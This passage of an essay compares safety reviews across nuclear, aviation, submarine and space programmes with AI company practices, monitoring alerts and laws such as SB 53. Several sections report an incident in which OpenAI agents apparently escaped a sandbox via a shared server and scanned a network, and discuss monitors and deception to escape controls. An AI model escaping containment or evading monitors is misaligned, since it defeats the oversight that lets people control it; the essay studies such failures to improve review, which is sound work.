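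At Three Mile Island in 1979, four small failures coincided. They included closed backup valves, with their warning light hidden by a hanging tag, and a stuck relief valve whose indicator suggested it was working. Three of the four had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Barkett and colleagues treat the accident as a failure to pass on information. Both accounts may be partly right, because better reporting could have revealed the individual faults even if nobody had predicted the combination.

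Normal accidents are hard for a reviewer to foresee because failures can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion sets of four. Considering every set of four, at one per second, would take more than 1,300 years. Engineers can rule out most sets in groups, but a normal accident comes from a set they had no reason to examine further.

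Perrow concludes that people should redesign, scale back or abandon systems of this kind if an accident could be catastrophic. He excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez from this argument because he considers them avoidable results of large mistakes. The Nimrod fire also looks like an ordinary failure by his definition, because it needed only fuel and a hot pipe. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. A shared server connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, which is typical of a complex system. But OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks to intervene, so the system was not tightly coupled.

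Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, lists what such organisations seem to share. Their leaders put safety first, they have independent backups, they train constantly and study near misses, and they let the people closest to a danger act on it. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe add that managers should defer to expertise, which at Thiokol would have left the launch recommendation with the engineers.

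These conclusions come from a few studies, and the researchers chose organisations that were already doing well. This is the selection problem in reverse, because other organisations may have had the same habits and suffered disasters anyway. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) also argues that the debate confuses reliability with safety. A part can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause a disaster, as the 737 MAX's flight-control software did when it responded to a false sensor reading.

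The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have more discipline, more money or a stronger reason to avoid accidents. Sagan still found a series of near-accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where a fault made it signal war instead of an intrusion. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone inserted a training tape that simulated a missile attack, and they reported a real attack.

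The Wisconsin alarm was itself a safety device. *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of Sagan's research, gives three reasons why such events happen: extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people protect their own group's interests instead of learning from near misses.

Perrow thinks Sagan's evidence counts against the high-reliability researchers, and it does show that discipline and money were not enough to prevent dangerous errors. But those researchers also recommend letting people close to a problem act at once, as the man on the runway did. Sagan gives more of the credit to luck and individual common sense. The absence of an accidental nuclear war can't settle the matter, partly because such a war might have left nobody to study it. Also, the 77 years without one since the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 are compatible, at 95% confidence,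 with a risk of up to about 4% a year.

### Failures that tests could not reveal

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer describes a different kind of unavoidable accident. Engineers have to rely on beliefs about how materials and machines behave, and a well-supported belief can still be wrong. Downer calls an accident that results from such a belief an epistemic accident.

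His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off the Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps between them, so that any tear would open one panel and stop. To check for metal fatigue, Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in an aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. It had also driven blades through a pressurised section, and the skin had torn safely.

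But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew short trips through salty air. Water had got between badly glued layers of metal and corroded them. Tiny cracks then formed along a row of rivets and joined suddenly into one long crack that the straps could not stop. Engineers had not believed such cracks could grow so far between inspections.

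Downer does not claim that most accidents are like this, and he accepts that companies could use the idea to escape blame. His example is also open to dispute, because the American accident investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that some early 737s had faulty bonding that led to cracks. A reviewer might therefore have asked why the test used a well-bonded fuselage, without predicting how the cracks would join. Downer would reply that every test leaves something out and engineers can only guess which omissions matter.

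Epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative designs, and they tend to recur until someone understands the cause. Civil aviation became very safe partly by changing designs slowly and learning from decades of crashes. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that people can know how reliable jetliners are but not how reliable nuclear reactors are. AI models fall between the two. Heavy use quickly reveals a model's common faults, but companies replace models within months, so much of what they learn is about an older design.

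### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a hard case because the physics behind it was known long before anyone discovered the effect. If nuclear war set enough cities on fire, soot could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight around the world for years. The cold and dark would ruin harvests, including those of countries that had taken no part in the war.

An eighteenth-century law gives the share of sunlight that passes through an absorbing layer as *e*^(−τ), where τ is the mass of soot above each square metre multiplied by the area over which each gram absorbs the incoming light. Suppose 100 million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, which is about 0.39 grams per square metre, and each gram absorbs the light falling on 5 square metres. Then τ is about 2, and only 14% of the direct light from an overhead sun gets through. With one million tonnes, 98% gets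 through. A physicist could have done this calculation in the 1950s, but would have had no good figure for the amount of soot.

Others had asked how nuclear war might affect the climate. A RAND Corporation memorandum of 1966 noted that large fires might alter local weather, but it concentrated on dust. A National Academy of Sciences study in 1975 examined dust and damage to the ozone layer but left out smoke. In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks realised how much sunlight smoke could block while writing about the atmosphere after a nuclear war for *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal. The following year, Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the resulting cooling and called it nuclear winter. Turco worked for a company that did defence research, but the idea did not come from the people who planned nuclear attacks.

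Those planners had no entry for fire in their damage tables, so they had no need to estimate smoke. The government paid for research on how weapons destroy targets and, later, on some of their effects on the atmosphere, but it had not made anyone responsible for studying how smoke from the targets would affect the atmosphere. The failure therefore looks more like an unasked question than simple ignorance. But the question was less obvious than it now seems. The 1983 team drew on studies of dust storms on Mars and on the new theory that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, neither of which a reviewer in 1955 would have had. By the late 1970s, a reviewer could have identified the danger but could not have estimated its size.

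Scientists still can't say with confidence how large the climate effect of a nuclear war would be. Congress asked for a new assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report describes the danger as serious, but the committee did no modelling of its own and did not predict a climate outcome for any particular war. The report's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, whereas many older studies assumed tens of thousands.

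The committee found major uncertainty about what would burn in a modern city, how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. Height matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. The committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, to coordinate better estimates of what would burn, a question that people outside the weapons programme raised in 1982.

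### Reviews that changed a decision

Some reviews do stop or change a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of a leap in hacking ability. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a study of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

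The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of about two months. Nobody can know how many attacks it prevented, if any. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable the model is, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from the safety review. The amount of harm prevented by cancelling the Urraca nuclear test is just as uncertain.

Successful reviews leave less evidence than failed ones. After an accident, investigators can demand documents, but a cancelled test leads to complaints about wasted money rather than an investigation. Companies also choose which successes to publish, so they may announce a cautious release that reflects well on them and say nothing about a model they abandoned because it behaved badly.

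The best-documented successes are cases where a reviewer blocked something and others went ahead with it. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Companies sold it in other countries, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States had very few cases, mostly from tablets that the company had given to doctors for trials. Kelsey's first concern was nerve damage in adults, but she did not need to foresee the birth defects to prevent them, because she insisted that the company show the drug was safe. AI may eventually provide a similar comparison, if one company freely releases a capability that another has held back.

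## Reforms and what is known of their results

Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide because the manufacturer had to satisfy her and she did not work for it. Reformers have tried to give other reviewers the same independence and authority, and the US Navy's submarine service has gone furthest. Other reforms change how reviewers look for hazards, or make companies legally accountable for their reviews. A few reforms have track records spanning decades, but most of those in AI companies are less than two years old.

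### Submarines after the loss of Thresher

USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown. The Navy thinks that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, that spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on the understanding that this would not delay the ship. The test found defects, but Thresher still sailed. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that 14% of the tested joints were below standard, which implies more than 400 weak joints in the whole submarine.

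Within two months, the Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooded submarine back to the surface. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Anyone who works on a covered part signs a record of what they did, and the Navy keeps the records of materials, work and tests for the life of the submarine. If the record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the part, even if the work was good. Before sea trials, auditors check a sample of the submarine's records and equipment. Other audits cover the organisations that do the work, including contractors and Navy headquarters.

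The programme manager then presents the evidence to a certifying official, with a technical authority and the safety office in the room. These three offices are independent of one another, and any of them can stop the certification until a problem is resolved. Only the technical authority can approve a departure from a standard, so the programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, cannot waive a standard.

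SUBSAFE therefore fixes the last step in the process, where someone has to act on a finding. It also settles in advance that safety has to be proven, so a missing weld record is enough to keep a submarine from its trials. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to show that the shuttle's seals would fail.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan thought the programme would not have saved it. NAVSEA (2024), the command that runs the programme, reports that no certified submarine had been lost at sea by April 2024.

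The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. At that rate, one every six years, the Navy would have expected to lose about ten more submarines by 2024, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 2,000. If a smaller fleet halved the expected number to five, the chance would still have been only 4%. Safety clearly improved after 1963, and SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the improvement. But two of the three post-war losses involved a battery fire and a collision, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent, so better training and stricter reactor standards must have helped too.

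SUBSAFE may also have saved USS San Francisco, which made it home after hitting an undersea mountain in 2005. Two officers quoted in The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) called the programme critical to the submarine's return.

The programme has weakened at times. In the mid-1980s, after a run of faults in SUBSAFE components, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985, more than 20 years after the programme began. In 2003, Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to check the work.

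A system that relies on records is also vulnerable to falsified ones. For 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, sold the Navy steel castings for submarine hulls, many of which had failed laboratory tests. Its director of metallurgy falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty to major fraud on USA*. A laboratory employee discovered the altered test cards in 2017. Prosecutors did not say whether the castings came under SUBSAFE, but its paper evidence could be falsified in the same way. An independent laboratory that retested a random 2% of the productions would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all 240 falsified ones (0.98²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.008).

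### British military aviation after Nimrod

Haddon-Cave wanted a regulator that the people running aircraft programmes could not overrule. He recommended a single authority for all three services that would report directly to the Ministry of Defence's Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. The ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's check on his recommendations.

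The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014), a presentation by a senior officer of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). One of the four it rejected would have let the MAA release aircraft into service. The MAA writes the rules, audits those who must follow them and can issue notices that restrict flying.

In 2015, the ministry put the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) inside a new Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates safety on land and at sea. The MAA's director now gets his powers from a letter issued by the head of that body, according to the MAA's *About us*. The reporting line still leads to the defence secretary, so the MAA did not obviously lose formal independence. But people in military aviation told auditors in 2017 that they feared the MAA would lose its focus on aircraft.

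The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) included British civilian regulators and French and German military ones. It called the MAA "largely effective" but found that it had too few suitable staff. Military staff moved on after 15 months to two years. About 13,000 safety reports arrived annually, more than the staff could analyse properly. Staff had known about problems with two aircraft types, Sentry and Tutor, for about six months, but the database meant to track such risks showed none. Some of the people the MAA regulated had also come to rely on it to find their faults.

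The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) used its power to stop work in the year to March 2026, when it halted all crewed flying at one unit, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026). The report rates safety assurance as moderate in the RAF's Air Command and limited in the Army and Navy. These ratings are weak evidence that the MAA works, because the Defence Safety Authority, which gives them, is the MAA's parent body.

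The assurance grades have been poor forecasts. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2024* (2025) rated the Army's safety assurance moderate and described its audits and inspections as robust. Within months, assurance on the Ajax vehicle failed for the second time, and the Army's grade fell to limited the following year. The grade covered the whole Army, not just Ajax, but the authority now warns that internal assurance and expressions of confidence "do not reliably predict safe outcomes".

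The ministry also has to assess how any major change to its structure will affect safety, but staff began assessing the 2025 reforms less than a month before the first phase ended, too late to influence the decisions. However, the ministry has been working through a backlog of recommendations from accident inquiries, and the number still open fell from 543 in March 2024 to 394 two years later.

### NASA after Columbia

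NASA had access to the Navy's example before it lost another shuttle. Under an exchange that began in 2002, 40 Navy staff spent 13 to 17 January 2003 at the Kennedy Space Center, learning how NASA checked the shuttle's safety. Columbia lifted off from there on 16 January. A piece of foam from the fuel tank hit its wing, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven astronauts.

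The Columbia Accident Investigation Board named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes NASA could copy. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set technical requirements and decide every waiver, which would have taken that power from managers in the position Mulloy held before Challenger.

NASA set up an independent technical authority and gave named engineers warrants like those in the Navy. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced it with a system run through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. This brought the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but the centres also depended on the programmes for much of their work.

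The new arrangement was tested at a review in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, since a crew with a damaged shuttle could have waited on the space station for rescue. Discovery returned safely. Their objection reached the top of the agency intact, unlike the one Thiokol's engineers raised before the Challenger launch in 1986. But they could not stop the launch, whereas their counterparts in the submarine service could have.

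The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. By the calculation used for the 24 flights before Challenger, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight, so it is weak evidence about the reforms. A better sign came in 2024, when NASA doubted the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule and brought it home empty, leaving its two astronauts on the space station for months. The capsule's safe landing doesn't show that the caution was mistaken. However, the decision was easier because NASA had another company's capsule available.

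### Starting from the harm

A reviewer with the power to stop work can use it only on hazards that somebody has noticed. Engineers usually look for hazards with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they ask how each part might fail and what would follow. This method can miss accidents in which every part works as specified.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm and was used in the missile-defence study. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, sets out four steps. The 737 MAX is a convenient example, although the method is easy to apply well when one knows what happened.

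1. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death of the people aboard, and one such condition is an aircraft descending out of control.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller receives. It would show the pilots and the flight-control software both moving the tail, and the software relying on a single sensor.
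3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long. A nose-down command is dangerous when the nose is not too high.
4. They work out how that could come about. The software might believe a false sensor reading, for instance, and the pilots might be too busy with other alarms to recognise the problem.

This mainly repairs scope, because the analysts can include managers and regulators in the diagram as well as machines.

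The handbook reports that in comparisons on real systems, STPA found every problem that older methods found, plus further problems with software and interactions, and took less time. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good design because it rules out hindsight, but the handbook was written by people promoting their own method.

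Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) found a smaller difference when they applied FMEA and STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system. Both methods found almost all the same types of hazard. FMEA identified more failures of individual parts, and STPA more software errors and slightly more problems in how parts interact. An organisation with time for both methods would therefore do better to use both than to switch from one to the other. Neither comparison shows that users of STPA have fewer accidents.

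AI companies have barely tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a structured method for identifying hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He also noted that the leading companies did not describe any structured way of identifying hazards.

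The pre-mortem is a quick review method that the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Once a team knows the plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. They spend a few minutes writing down reasons, without discussion. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all, and the team revises the plan. The method relies on people finding it easier to explain an outcome once they assume it has happened. Because everyone is asked to criticise the plan, it may also help a junior engineer's worry reach the person who decides.

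The evidence for pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. In 2010, Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment could not show whether they were. A pre-mortem takes only about an hour, so there is little to lose by holding one in a review that has no better way of inviting doubts.

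### Measures in AI companies

| Measure | What it is meant to repair | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch (OpenAI, May 2025) | Decisions that ignore testers' doubts | One known case, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Staff pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes (OpenAI, August 2026) | Warnings that nobody acts on | Adopted, with no published results |
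| Severity levels for escalation, and automatic shutdown if nobody answers (OpenAI, August 2026) | Warnings that do not reach the right people | Still in development when announced |
| Outside assessors with continuing access (Anthropic, October 2026; OpenAI, November 2026) | Tests that only the company can see | Agreements in place, too recent to judge |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research (Anthropic, November 2026) | Internal use that escapes review | Announced as an experiment |

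After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions or rough measurements raised concerns, even when an A/B test looked good. It kept that commitment when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell from one case how consistently it applies the rule, because they do not learn about the doubts it overrides.

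OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule after the attack on Hugging Face. Monitors read the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

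The value of the alerts depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. Responders who see an agent scanning a network during a hacking test, as in June, might still dismiss the alert as false because the scanning was part of the test, unless the company's severity levels classify it as a real incident. Frequent alerts would make dismissal more likely. If OpenAI made 20,000 runs a day and the monitors wrongly paged staff about one in 1,000, responders would have to clear 20 false alarms a day.

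OpenAI may also have changed who does the work behind its release reviews. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, cites an August 2026 *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and assigned the work on biological and cyber threats to senior staff in separate teams. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for each field of risk all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, treats the matter as disputed. The newspaper's and the company's accounts both describe specialists in separate fields, an arrangement that can put reviewers closer to the research but makes structural secrecy more likely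 if only one senior person sees all of their work.

Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses harm a model could do inside the company before any release. Amodei announced it together with the delay to the company's next training run. Two weeks may not be long. If testers take 60 days on average to find a problem, as in the earlier GPT-4 example, they have about a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days. The wait would be more useful if the company also decided in advance which findings would extend it.

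The use of outside assessors is a larger change. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's four outside organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Continuing access, unlike METR's brief visits after the Hugging Face attack, should let assessors see decisions as people make them.

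METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can publish what it finds, but it cannot order the company to stop. Bank examiners have legal powers, but even these are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

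### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for the most capable AI models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. Unlike most release reviews, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models. Developers send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

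Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows catastrophic risk has increased. Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the deception criterion could have applied.

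The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what is being done about their report. The recipients listed in the law do not include outside evaluators such as METR, which may matter to staff who deal with METR, as Korbak does.

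The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and he does not appear to have announced any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion by August, according to ETV Bharat, so it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Because the law holds companies to their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to word those frameworks loosely.

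Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must generally use independent outside evaluators. They promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about these risks to the authorities, and to remind staff of that protection every year. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a major cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

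Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, and no fine seems to have been made public. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion.

Incident reports can improve later reviews only if they explain what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a draft of the code required companies to analyse root causes without telling them how. It proposes that developers keep logs of agents' activity, including their written reasoning, and give investigators access to them. Its method sorts causes into the design of the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors. The method has no separate category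 for managers' decisions, although the aviation method the paper cites as a model starts with the organisation. An investigator who used only these categories on the Hugging Face attack could explain why the agents left the sandbox, but would have nowhere obvious to record why OpenAI restarted the tests.
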